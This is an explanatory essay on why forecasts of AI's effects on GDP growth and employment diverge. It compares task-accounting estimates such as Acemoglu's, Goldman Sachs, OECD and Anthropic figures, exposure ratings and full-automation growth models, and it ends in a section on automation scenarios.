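# Why Expert Forecasts of AI's Economic Effects Diverge, and How Selective Searching Can Support Any View

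## What the forecasts predict and how far apart they are

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, economists, banks, international organisations and AI researchers have made very different forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect output and employment. In the lowest well-known forecast, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth over a decade, while in the highest, the world economy grows by 30% a year. On jobs, some people expect AI to create more work than it removes, and others warn of unemployment at levels last seen in the Great Depression. Much of this gap is real disagreement about the future, but some of it comes from comparing forecasts that measure different things, over different periods, under different assumptions.

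### The basic measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. US GDP grew by about 2.4% a year after inflation between 2021 and 2025, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists and other forecasters.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people find better ways of working or get more machines to work with. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises only when the same workers produce more with the same equipment. TFP gains are usually smaller. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. The same calculation gave 0.4 to 0.9 points for US labour productivity. Both ranges appear in *Forecasts of AI &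 Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a collection of fourteen forecasts and their assumptions by Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

There are two common measures for jobs. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) that is out of work and looking. In the US it was 4.1% in mid-2026. The labour-force participation rate is the share of all adults who are in the labour force, about 62% in early 2026. Someone who loses a job and stops looking for another is no longer counted as unemployed and only lowers the participation rate. AI could therefore push many people out of work permanently while the unemployment rate hardly changed.

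Forecasts of output also depend on whether AI makes the economy bigger once, after which growth returns to its old pace (a level effect), or raises the pace itself, for instance by speeding up research, so that the gap to the old path widens every year (a growth effect). Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek worked through both cases in 2023. They supposed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, for an 18% gain in output. Spread over ten years, that adds roughly 1.7 points of growth a year, after which the extra growth stops. An economy that would otherwise have grown by a third over 20 years grows by nearly 60% instead. If faster innovation also adds one point of growth in every year, the economy almost doubles. A ten-year average doesn't distinguish the two cases very well, though they lead to quite different levels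 of output in the long run.

Growth rates are also hard to judge intuitively. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) advise first estimating how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the yearly rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds revolutionary, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make a country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

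### The spread in growth forecasts

Six of the forecasts in Cunningham's compilation show the range. The lowest is from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. The forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, is slightly higher, followed by those from the OECD and the bank Goldman Sachs. The forecasts from the research group Epoch AI's GATE model and from a paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh are far higher than the other four.

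| Forecast | Date | Outcome and place | Period | Figure as published | Growth added, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | TFP, US | Ten years | At most 0.71% in total | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | Productivity and GDP, US | To 2035 | 1.5% in total | 0.15 |
| OECD | December 2024 | TFP, US | Ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Labour productivity, US | Ten years after widespread adoption | Just under 1.5 points a year | 1.5 |
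| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Output, advanced economy | Full automation within 20 years | 18% growth a year | About 16 |
| GATE (Epoch AI) | March 2025 | Output, world | By 2035 | 30% growth a year | About 27 |

Cunningham's summary table lists the 18% and the 30% as "excess" growth, but both are total growth rates. Subtracting ordinary growth of 2% for an advanced economy and 3% for the world leaves excess growth of about 16 and 27 percentage points.

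The low and middle figures mostly come from multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the saving on each task. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. The 18% and 30% figures come from growth models in which machines can eventually do all or most work, so the supply of workers no longer limits output.

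The fourteen forecasts are also not all independent. The 1.5-point rise in yearly productivity growth listed for the Bank for International Settlements is an assumption. Its economists took the number from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, then worked out what would follow from it. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank applied Acemoglu's method to Europe and got roughly 0.2 and 0.3 points a year.

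Forecasts published in 2026 still differ. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. That is a little above the 1.9% to 2.1% that most official and private forecasters expect for this decade. The difference could reflect an AI effect of perhaps half a point, but the economists were forecasting total growth without isolating AI's share.

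In September, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, laid out three possible paths for the US to 2030. Their paper came from The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes the AI model Claude. Without AI, GDP in their model grows by 2% a year. By 2030 it grows by 2.4% in the "modest" scenario, 5.4% in the "substantial" one and 15.4% in the "extreme" one. They attach no probabilities to any of these. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case worked better as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case already understated what was visible in the data, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

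In an essay published the same month, Moll and Imas say they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. But they have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

Korinek co-authored the estimates of an 18% gain spread over a decade and of 18% growth every year, as well as the three scenarios ranging from 2.4% to 15.4%. These figures don't contradict each other, since each rests on different assumptions, but "Korinek's forecast" could refer to any of them.

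### The spread in job forecasts

The best-known moderate forecast for employment also comes from Goldman Sachs. In January 2026 two of its economists, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, published a paper on whether to fear a "job apocalypse". They estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work hours, and Fortune (2026) summed up their level of concern as "Quite, but not too much". According to AEI, a Washington think tank, their central scenario has firms adopting AI over about a decade and unemployment rising by a little over half a percentage point at its peak, or around one million people. The rise doubles to about 1.2 points if adoption is faster or if AI replaces more labour than earlier technologies did. If all the adverse assumptions hold at once, it reaches 2.4 points, though the economists expect even that unemployment to be temporary.

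The same bank also produced a much more alarming forecast. By July 2026 Briggs expected AI to displace 9% of US workers, about 15 million people, and the OECD put the 15 million figure in the headline of *Goldman Sachs Economist Warns AI May Displace 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). But Briggs explained in a Goldman Sachs podcast that, even with 9% displaced, unemployment should rise by less than one percentage point in any given year. The bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, told a Goldman Sachs audience that his "best guess" is that unemployment in ten years will be close to today's 4.1%.

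These numbers are consistent if the job losses are spread over time. If 9% of workers lose their jobs over ten years, that is 0.9% a year. When Korinek and colleagues asked how long a worker displaced by AI would search for new work, the median American expected eight months. At that pace, about 0.6% of workers would be between jobs because of AI at any one time. This is rough arithmetic, not the bank's own method, but the result is close to the bank's. If the same 9% lost their jobs over three years, the figure would rise to 2%, and higher still because people would take longer to find work with so many searching at once. In Goldman Sachs' account, Briggs likewise expects a 0.6-point rise in unemployment if the transition takes a decade and "much larger" effects if it comes early.

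At the other end, some forecasters warn of 10% to 20% unemployment within one to five years, the best known being Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* compares this range directly with Goldman Sachs's half point. But Goldman's figure is an increase in unemployment rather than a level, so the fair comparison is a rise of 6 to 16 points against a rise of about half a point. The warning is still more than ten times as large, so this disagreement looks real. The US has had unemployment above 10% for an extended period only during the Great Depression. In the three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, unemployment stays at 3.9% and 4.6% in the milder two and reaches 11.9% only in the extreme one.

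Others besides Goldman Sachs are optimistic. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a group, including several prominent investors, that expects AI to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs therefore differ in direction as well as size.

### How forecasts can differ without disagreeing

A single report can contain two numbers that look like conflicting forecasts. Goldman Sachs's 2023 report forecast that AI would raise US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year and global GDP by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. The first number is about twice the second because one is for US productivity and the other is for global GDP. The gap in percentage points is wider in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where total factor productivity grows by 7.3% in the year to 2030 and GDP grows by 15.4%,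 largely because the country has built up a capital stock 56% bigger than it would have had without AI.

The choice of outcome also affects assessments of the present. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply, while the effects of AI on productivity and the labour market still looked small. Someone who follows investment will therefore think the AI boom is much further along than someone who follows productivity will.

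The forecasts also cover different periods. Acemoglu's ten years began in 2024. Goldman Sachs's ten years begin only after widespread adoption, which in past cases meant about half of businesses using a technology, often some 20 years after the breakthrough. Both forecasts would be right if AI added 0.07 points a year up to 2034 and 1.5 points a year in some later decade. The period matters even within a single projection. Penn Wharton estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. Because most of the gain comes early, the yearly average is much higher over ten years than over fifty. The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, by contrast, diverge almost entirely after 2027, so no one could tell a modest future from an extreme one using only data up to the end of 2026.

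Forecasts also differ in whether they assume a particular scenario. An unconditional forecast averages over all scenarios, weighted by their probability, while a conditional forecast describes what would happen if one scenario came true. Karger and colleagues asked the same economists for both. The median unconditional forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 58.3%. The median was 55.0% under "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. For growth in the late 2040s, the unconditional forecast was 2.5% and the rapid-progress forecast was 3.5%. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If growth in that scenario is one percentage point higher than otherwise, a 14% chance of it should raise the unconditional forecast by only 0.14 points. An economist can therefore believe that very capable AI would change the economy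 a good deal and still forecast little change overall.

Conversely, a dramatic number need not be anyone's expectation. GATE produces 30% growth under its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has cited longer timelines and doubts about the model as reasons for not personally predicting such growth within ten years.

### A worked example

One much-quoted comparison has all of these problems. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Shenk (2026) compared Acemoglu's 0.71% with Korinek's 18% and called it a 25-fold difference. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.71% is a total for ten years and the 18% is a rate for a single year.

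To compare them, first divide Acemoglu's total by ten, which gives 0.07 points of added growth a year. Then take the normal 2% away from Korinek's 18%, which leaves 16 points. Sixteen is more than 200 times 0.07. So the two figures are much further apart than the article suggested, and the correction makes the spread look worse. (Shenk did take care over this elsewhere: the article's chart puts the forecasts on a common footing by assuming 2% baseline growth.)

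The forecasts also measure different outcomes, since Acemoglu's figure is for TFP and Korinek's is for output. Aghion and Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get labour productivity gains, which accounts for the extra capital that firms install. Applying that multiplier raises Acemoglu's 0.07 to roughly 0.1 and lowers the ratio to about 150.

Korinek and Suh's 18% growth figure applies only to a scenario where machines can do all work within 20 years, while in Acemoglu's calculation AI affects less than 5% of tasks in ten. So even the factor of 150 between their figures does not measure how far Korinek and Acemoglu disagree. To measure that, we would need to know how much growth Acemoglu would expect from full automation, or how likely Korinek thinks full automation is.

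## Calculations that build a forecast from lists of tasks

Most of the low and middle growth forecasts are calculated from a list of the tasks that make up people's jobs. The forecaster judges which tasks AI can do or speed up, then adds up the savings. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and cite results from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. The method needs only three or four inputs, though, so it is fairly easy to see which ones two forecasters disagree about and what evidence each has.

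### From a list of tasks to a growth rate

The list usually comes from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Forecasters then need a rating of how exposed each task is to AI, and many take theirs from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do at high quality: none, under 50%, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, or all of it. The Penn Wharton forecast, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), used these ratings to estimate that AI could do about 75% of the work in office support, 63% in computing and mathematics, 14% in factory production and under 3% in cleaning and groundskeeping. Weighting exposure by wages then gives the exposed share of the whole economy.

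An exposed task isn't necessarily worth automating, because the software may cost more to set up and check than the worker's time is worth. So the forecaster also has to estimate what share of exposed tasks firms would profit from handing over, and how much they would save on each. The savings usually come from workplace trials. Trials measure savings in labour, and labour is only part of what a task costs, so Acemoglu also multiplies by labour's share. His formula is:

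**TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of the cost**

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, justifies multiplying savings by shares of GDP. In an economy with competitive markets, a small productivity improvement in one activity raises economy-wide TFP by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of GDP (strictly, its sales relative to GDP). Suppose bookkeeping takes up 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper. Doing the same bookkeeping then frees resources worth 0.1% of GDP. In competitive markets those resources are worth about the same wherever they go next, so output rises by about 0.1%, and the forecaster can add this gain to those from other activities without knowing where the resources went.

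Hulten's theorem, which estimates the gain in output by multiplying the tasks' share of costs by the percentage saved, is accurate only for small changes. If AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 10% of the economy's costs by 27%, output rises by about 3% under any reasonable assumption about demand. If AI cuts their cost by 90%, output rises by about 10% if people keep using these tasks in the same proportion to everything else, and by about 26% if people buy enough more of them to keep spending the same share of their money on them. Monopolies and other distortions also make the estimate less accurate, because prices then no longer reflect what resources are worth elsewhere.

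The calculation also covers only work that people already do. Arnon says the Penn Wharton estimate leaves out changes in product quality, new products and kinds of work, and faster innovation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly criticizes this kind of omission, arguing that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects in general but sets aside the channels that matter most. This seems a fair criticism of how widely people apply the result, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong for the channel Acemoglu did calculate.

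### Acemoglu's 0.71% and the 18% estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, used these inputs:

- **Exposure, 20%.** This comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
- **Worth automating, 23%.** A team led by Maja Svanberg at MIT studied computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. They found that, at the costs of the time, US firms would profit from automating 23% of the vision tasks that AI could do.
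- **Labour cost saving, 27%.** This is the average of two trials, one with a 40% gain in professional writing and one with a 14% gain in customer service.
- **Labour's share of the cost, about 57%.**

Multiplying gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071, or 0.71% over ten years. The first two factors mean AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks, and the last two mean it makes them about 15% cheaper. Acemoglu thinks 0.71% may be too high, because the trials tested easy-to-learn tasks and he expects smaller savings where good decisions depend on a lot of context. According to Cunningham, allowing for that brings the total below 0.53%.

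The 18% gain from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, also rests on Hulten's theorem, but it multiplies only two inputs: cognitive work's 60% share of the economy and the 30% productivity gain. The result is about 25 times Acemoglu's figure, and the ratio splits into three parts:

| Input | Acemoglu | Baily and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
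| Share of that worth automating | 0.23 | 1 (no discount) | 4.3 |
| Saving | 0.154 (0.27 × 0.57) | 0.30 | 1.9 |
| Total gain | 0.71% | 18% | 25 |

The largest ratio is for adoption, but it is hard to call this a disagreement. Baily and colleagues discuss slow adoption at some length, including the decades that electricity and early computers took to affect productivity, but they don't put a number on it. They introduce the 18% with "for instance" and spread it over "a decade or two". In the same article they call Goldman Sachs's estimate of a 7% rise in global GDP reasonable. So they seem to have meant the 18% as an illustration of how the theorem works, and readers who quote it as a forecast are misusing it.

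Most of the 1.9 ratio for savings comes from the labour share, because Acemoglu's 27% is close to the 30% that Baily and colleagues use. Acemoglu multiplies by the labour share (0.57) because he is estimating TFP, while Baily and colleagues apply their 30% directly to productivity and output. Dividing Acemoglu's total by 0.57 gives a rough labour productivity gain of 1.2% over ten years, which is probably where Haskel and Corrado's 0.12 points a year comes from. Baily and colleagues' estimate is then about 15 times Acemoglu's, rather than 25 times.

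The two forecasts do differ on the remaining input, exposure. Acemoglu counts only tasks that AI could do almost entirely. Baily and colleagues count all the paid work that cognitive workers do, including the parts that a language model couldn't do in 2023.

### Other forecasters' inputs

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and labour share but changed the other three inputs. They calculated 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

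Aghion and Bunel's most important change was to raise exposure from 20% to 60%. They took the 60% from a 2023 paper by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require rather than the tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues rated tasks and found exposure of only 18.5% in rich countries, so the choice between 20% and 60% depends largely on whether one rates abilities or tasks. The 60% is also a share of work, not of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two shares are similar.

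Their case for raising adoption to 50% is stronger. The 23% describes what was profitable at the costs of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI won't get any cheaper. Svanberg's team had modelled falling costs as well. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and at that pace the profitable share reaches roughly 50% in ten years. If costs halve every year, it reaches 80%. Aghion and Bunel also point out that computer vision may be a poor guide to language models. (The same 23% appears in the Penn Wharton forecast and the International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe, so one study of image software sets the adoption rate in at least three forecasts.)

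To estimate the savings, they added a third trial, in which programmers with an AI assistant gained 56%. Acemoglu had left it out because its task was too narrow. For customer service, they used a gain of about 25% instead of Acemoglu's 14%, because workers in that trial improved over their first few months with the tool. The new average is 40%.

Aghion and Bunel tried every combination of the inputs they found plausible and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also made an estimate without a task list. AI would add 0.8 points a year if it raised productivity growth as much as computers did in the US around 2000, and 1.3 points if it raised it as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s. Both figures are higher than their task-based estimate but close enough to give it mild support. But comparing AI with two of history's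 most successful technologies assumes a good deal about AI.

Arnon made fewer changes in the Penn Wharton estimate. The biggest was to double exposure to 40%, even though both forecasters used the same ratings. Arnon kept the 23%, started with savings of 25% that rise to 40% over the coming decades, and added an adoption timetable based on earlier technologies, which 40% to 50% of workers were using after a decade.

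Arnon explains the doubling in an appendix. Eloundou and colleagues also gave their five categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu read the middle score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do 50% of the task. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, so he dropped the whole category. But the category was originally defined as 50% to 90%, and Arnon counts those tasks at 70%. If Acemoglu had used 40% in his own formula, his total, the best-known low estimate, would have been about 1.4% instead of 0.71%. Neither figure is large, but the difference seems to come from how he read one score.

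The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) assumes a saving of 30% per task, close to Acemoglu's figure, but adds up the gains differently. It calculates them sector by sector, then adds the benefit that other sectors get from cheaper inputs, as when a manufacturer pays less for accounting. Finally, it subtracts for a problem that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. If some sectors, such as software, become much more productive and people don't want much more of what they make, spending shifts to sectors that haven't improved, such as nursing, and this slows average productivity growth.

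In their scenarios, the gains depend most on how quickly AI is adopted and how many sectors benefit. The gains are larger if AI is combined with robots, because manual work then becomes more productive too, which reduces the Baumol problem. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues extended the method to other large economies in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*. Some of the gains there were up to 50% smaller than in the US and Britain, partly because the other countries have smaller finance and computing sectors.

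The OECD group has since raised its range for TFP growth to 0.3–0.9 points a year, in the abstract for *AI and Productivity* (2026), a January conference session of the American Economic Association. The published version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries. Its estimates of the extra growth range from 0.1 points in farming, fishing and mining to as much as 3 points in computing, finance and professional services. The group now thinks the Baumol effect will be small as long as demand responds normally to prices or workers and capital can move between industries.

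### Anthropic's estimate from usage records

Anthropic based its January 2026 estimate on records of what people do with Claude, and *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares that estimate with Acemoglu's. For each task in the records, Claude estimated how long a professional would need without AI and how long the user had taken with it. These estimates implied an average speedup of 9 to 12 times, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in Acemoglu's trials. Anthropic estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for tasks where Claude fails and for slow steps elsewhere in the job.

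Two differences in method account for a factor of about 7.6 in the 25-fold gap between the estimates. Anthropic applies no adoption discount, which makes its estimate 4.3 times higher. It also measures labour productivity, so it doesn't multiply by the labour share, which raises the estimate by another factor of 1.75. That leaves a factor of only about 3.3 for differences in speedups and in the share of work that AI reaches, so Adhikari can't be right to attribute almost the whole gap to the speedups.

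The result also depends on the formula. Anthropic's baseline assumes that people keep spending the same share of their money on tasks however cheap they become. This assumption would hardly affect the result with savings of 27%, but with a tenfold speedup it accounts for the difference between the 10% and the 26% in the earlier example.

It is also unclear how much work the 1.8-point estimate covers. Adhikari reports that Claude's tasks make up 18% to 20% of US wages, about the same share that Acemoglu counts as exposed to AI. But by Anthropic's formula, a tenfold speedup on 19% of wages would add more than 4 points a year. The estimate is probably lower because Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 observations. Without that cut-off it rises to around 5 points, so the tasks behind the 1.8-point estimate probably cover much less than a fifth of wages. The cut-off is a sensible guard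 against noisy data, but it changes the estimate more than most of the economic assumptions do.

Anthropic leaves out the adoption discount on the grounds that anyone who already uses Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. That is true of the people in the records, but it doesn't show that everyone else with the same job will do the same within ten years, which the calculation assumes. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at, while researchers running a trial assign tasks whether or not they suit the tool. In addition, Claude is estimating its own usefulness. Adhikari raises the last two problems but notes that models improved between the trials of 2022 and 2023 and Anthropic's data from late 2025, so some of the larger speedup is probably real.

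The inputs of all six estimates are easier to compare side by side:

| Estimate | Exposed | Worth automating | Saving on each task | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.07 |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | 40% | 23%, rising | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | 0.15 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD, 2024) | Varies by sector | Varies by scenario | 30% | 0.25 to 0.6 |
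| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | 0.68 |
| Anthropic, from Adhikari | 18% to 20% of wages | No discount | 9 to 12 times faster | 1.8 (0.7 to 1.2 adjusted) |
| Baily and colleagues | 60% | No discount | 30% more productive | 1.8 if spread over ten years |

The last two rows are for labour productivity or output and the others are for TFP.

### Outdated inputs and slow adoption

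One objection to the lower estimates is that their inputs are old. The exposure ratings date from 2023, the trials tested chatbots and coding assistants from 2022 and 2023, and the 23% is based on what image software cost at about the same time. Using these inputs to forecast the decade to 2034 in effect means assuming that AI stops improving.

Putting newer AI into Acemoglu's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AI now saves 90% of the labour on a task instead of 27%. With the other inputs unchanged, the ten-year gain goes from 0.71% to 2.4%. If exposure also triples to 60%, it reaches 7%, or about 0.7 points a year. That is a much bigger effect, but it is still modest given that AI would be doing nearly all of the work on most exposed tasks. The 23% is holding it down. If firms automated every exposed task, the gain would be 31%. (These changes are too big for Hulten's theorem to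 be accurate, so the numbers are only a guide to which input matters.)

Some economists argue that adoption limits AI's economic effects more than capability does. Aghion and Bunel give the example of electricity. Early factories ran all their machines from one central shaft turned by a steam engine, and replacing that engine with an electric motor changed little. The gains came about thirty years later, once each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory into an assembly line.

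Verschuere and Cameron built a 2026 model around this idea. They distinguish how fast firms give workers AI tools from how fast firms reorganise work to benefit from them, and they think only reorganisation raises productivity. They also limit how much of a job AI can ever do, based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this rule, if a fifth of a process can't go any faster, the whole process can speed up at most five times, however fast the rest becomes. They estimate that AI can eventually automate 12% of construction and 68% of information, technology and finance, and that better models won't raise those ceilings because the rest is physical, regulated or personal work.

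They seem right that having the tools is different from benefiting from them. The fixed ceilings are harder to accept. Robots could do some of the physical work, governments can change regulations, and customers may come to trust AI with things they now want a person for. More importantly, a focus on adoption doesn't have to produce a small forecast. Verschuere and Cameron expect AI to add $1.5 trillion to US output within five years. That is about 5% of GDP, or a point a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. (They work for a commodity trading firm, and they disclose that the firm and they themselves could gain if AI-related assets rise.)

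Adoption may also be faster this time. Baily and colleagues point out that AI is software people can use on computers they already have, and that they can talk to it in ordinary language. Arnon cites a survey in which 26% of US workers were using generative AI at work by late 2024, somewhat ahead of earlier technologies at the same stage. But using a chatbot at work is more like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor than rearranging the factory to make better use of electricity.

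Adoption depends partly on capability. Firms adopt AI when it costs less than the alternative, including the cost of checking its work, and more reliable models need less checking. An economist who updates the savings for newer models but leaves the adoption rate at 23% has updated only half of the calculation. How quickly the 23% should rise is still a guess, though Aghion and Bunel's 50% is at least based on a cost trend.

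### How raters decide which work is exposed

The exposure input was already a problem before language models existed. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation (a probability above 70%), "perhaps" within a decade or two. They and a group of AI researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then used an algorithm to extend those labels to 702 occupations, based on how much each one required abilities such as dexterity, originality and persuasion.

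Three years later, in a paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the share of jobs at high risk at 9%, both for the US and on average across 21 countries. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and used the same 70% threshold, but they looked at what individual workers said they did. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, so every bookkeeping clerk counted as high risk. Only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey did their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. Once workers in the same occupation can have different scores, many of them move below the threshold, and even a small fall in estimated risk, from 80% to 65%, removes a worker from the count.

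US employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013, and unemployment fell from about 7% to 4.1% by mid-2026. These figures fit the 9% estimate much better than the 47% estimate, but they are an imperfect test. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could technically do, and they wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. The two decades they considered also don't end until 2033.

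Their ranking of occupations has arguably held up less well than their total. They thought most workers in transport, production and office support were at risk, and gave writers and some software developers about a 4% chance of automation. In Arnon's ratings, office support is still at the top, but transport is at 20%, production at 14%, and computing and mathematics at 63%. Each group mostly rated exposure to the technology of its own time, which was robots and self-driving vehicles in 2013 and chatbots a decade later.

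Newer ratings disagree about as much as the old ones. Goldman Sachs's economists assumed in 2023 that AI could do 13 of 39 types of work activity, up to a moderate level of difficulty. They counted a job as replaceable if at least half its tasks were exposed, and found that 7% of US jobs were. Arnon uses a similar threshold and gets 42%. Baily and colleagues quote Eloundou's team as finding that up to 49% of workers could eventually have half or more of their tasks done by AI. Since all three thresholds are nearly the same, most of the difference must come from judgements about individual tasks.

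Researchers increasingly use AI models to make those judgements, since there are far too many tasks for a few experts to rate carefully. The European Central Bank forecast used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help analyse 16,937 of them. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the model by giving three leading models the same tasks and the most widely used rating instructions. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement on individual ratings was as low as 57%.

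In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin reported that the share of occupations rated as having high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The growth formula multiplies by exposure, so a forecaster who took average exposure from the highest-rating model instead of the lowest would get 3.6 times as much growth. That is more than the threefold difference between Acemoglu's exposure estimate and that of Baily and colleagues.

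The choice of model also affects studies of what AI has already done to jobs, because researchers use exposure ratings to decide which workers to compare. When Yin and colleagues linked the ratings to county employment, one model's ratings showed a significant loss of jobs in exposed places. Another's showed a gain, though one too small to distinguish from zero. (Yin's article mentions the reversal without that qualification, which makes it sound more dramatic than it was.)

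This makes it harder to fix the problem of outdated inputs. A newer model could redo the ratings, but then the rater would change along with the technology. If GPT-5 rates more tasks as exposed than GPT-4 did, AI may have become more capable, or GPT-5 may apply the instructions more loosely. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University article about Yin's research, warns that new scores made this way will be biased relative to the old ones. Having several models rate both the old and the new technology would help to separate the two effects, though nobody would know which model to trust on the overall level of exposure.

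Usage records like Anthropic's don't require anyone to guess what AI could do, but they depend on who the users are. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) varied only the AI platform that supplied the exposure scores for an employment study. The estimated effect on employment since ChatGPT's release changed by a factor of 1.9. Scores from one company's consumer and business products gave effects in opposite directions. If programmers make up a large part of a platform's users, programming will look highly exposed partly for that reason.

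Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* points out that researchers can't yet compare the predictions with what happened, so they can't know whether any of the current ratings are correct. Better data may eventually show which ratings are most accurate.

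## Growth models in which AI can do most or all work

Exposure ratings matter much less in growth models whose builders assume that AI will eventually do most or all tasks. The builders then calculate the effects on output and wages. Some of these models produce growth of 18% or 30% a year, while in others with very similar equations, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. The builders disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over the last tasks that people do and how much those tasks would hold back the rest of the economy.

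### How growth could reach double digits

In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. A bakery with ten bakers gets a lot out of its first few ovens and almost nothing out of its fiftieth. So output per person can keep growing only if technology improves.

AI that could do any job would remove this limit, because the economy can produce the chips, data centres and (for physical work) robots that make up an AI worker. A country could invest part of its output in more machines and AI workers, get proportionally more output the next year, and invest again. Its growth would then depend on how much a machine produces relative to its cost and how much people reinvest, rather than on how fast the population grows.

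Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give this rapid expansion of the AI workforce as one reason growth might speed up about tenfold, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Another is that output jumps if machines take over many tasks within a few years. They also expect increasing returns. A bigger workforce has more ideas, and everyone can use each idea, so doubling all workers and machines more than doubles output. If AI also does research, better technology raises output, which funds more AI researchers, who improve the technology further.

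### Full automation in 5 or 20 years

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, and the threshold rises exponentially, much as computing power has. In two of the four scenarios, human work has a maximum complexity, so machines can eventually do all of it. This takes 20 years in the baseline scenario and 5 in the aggressive one. They took both numbers from a 2023 estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

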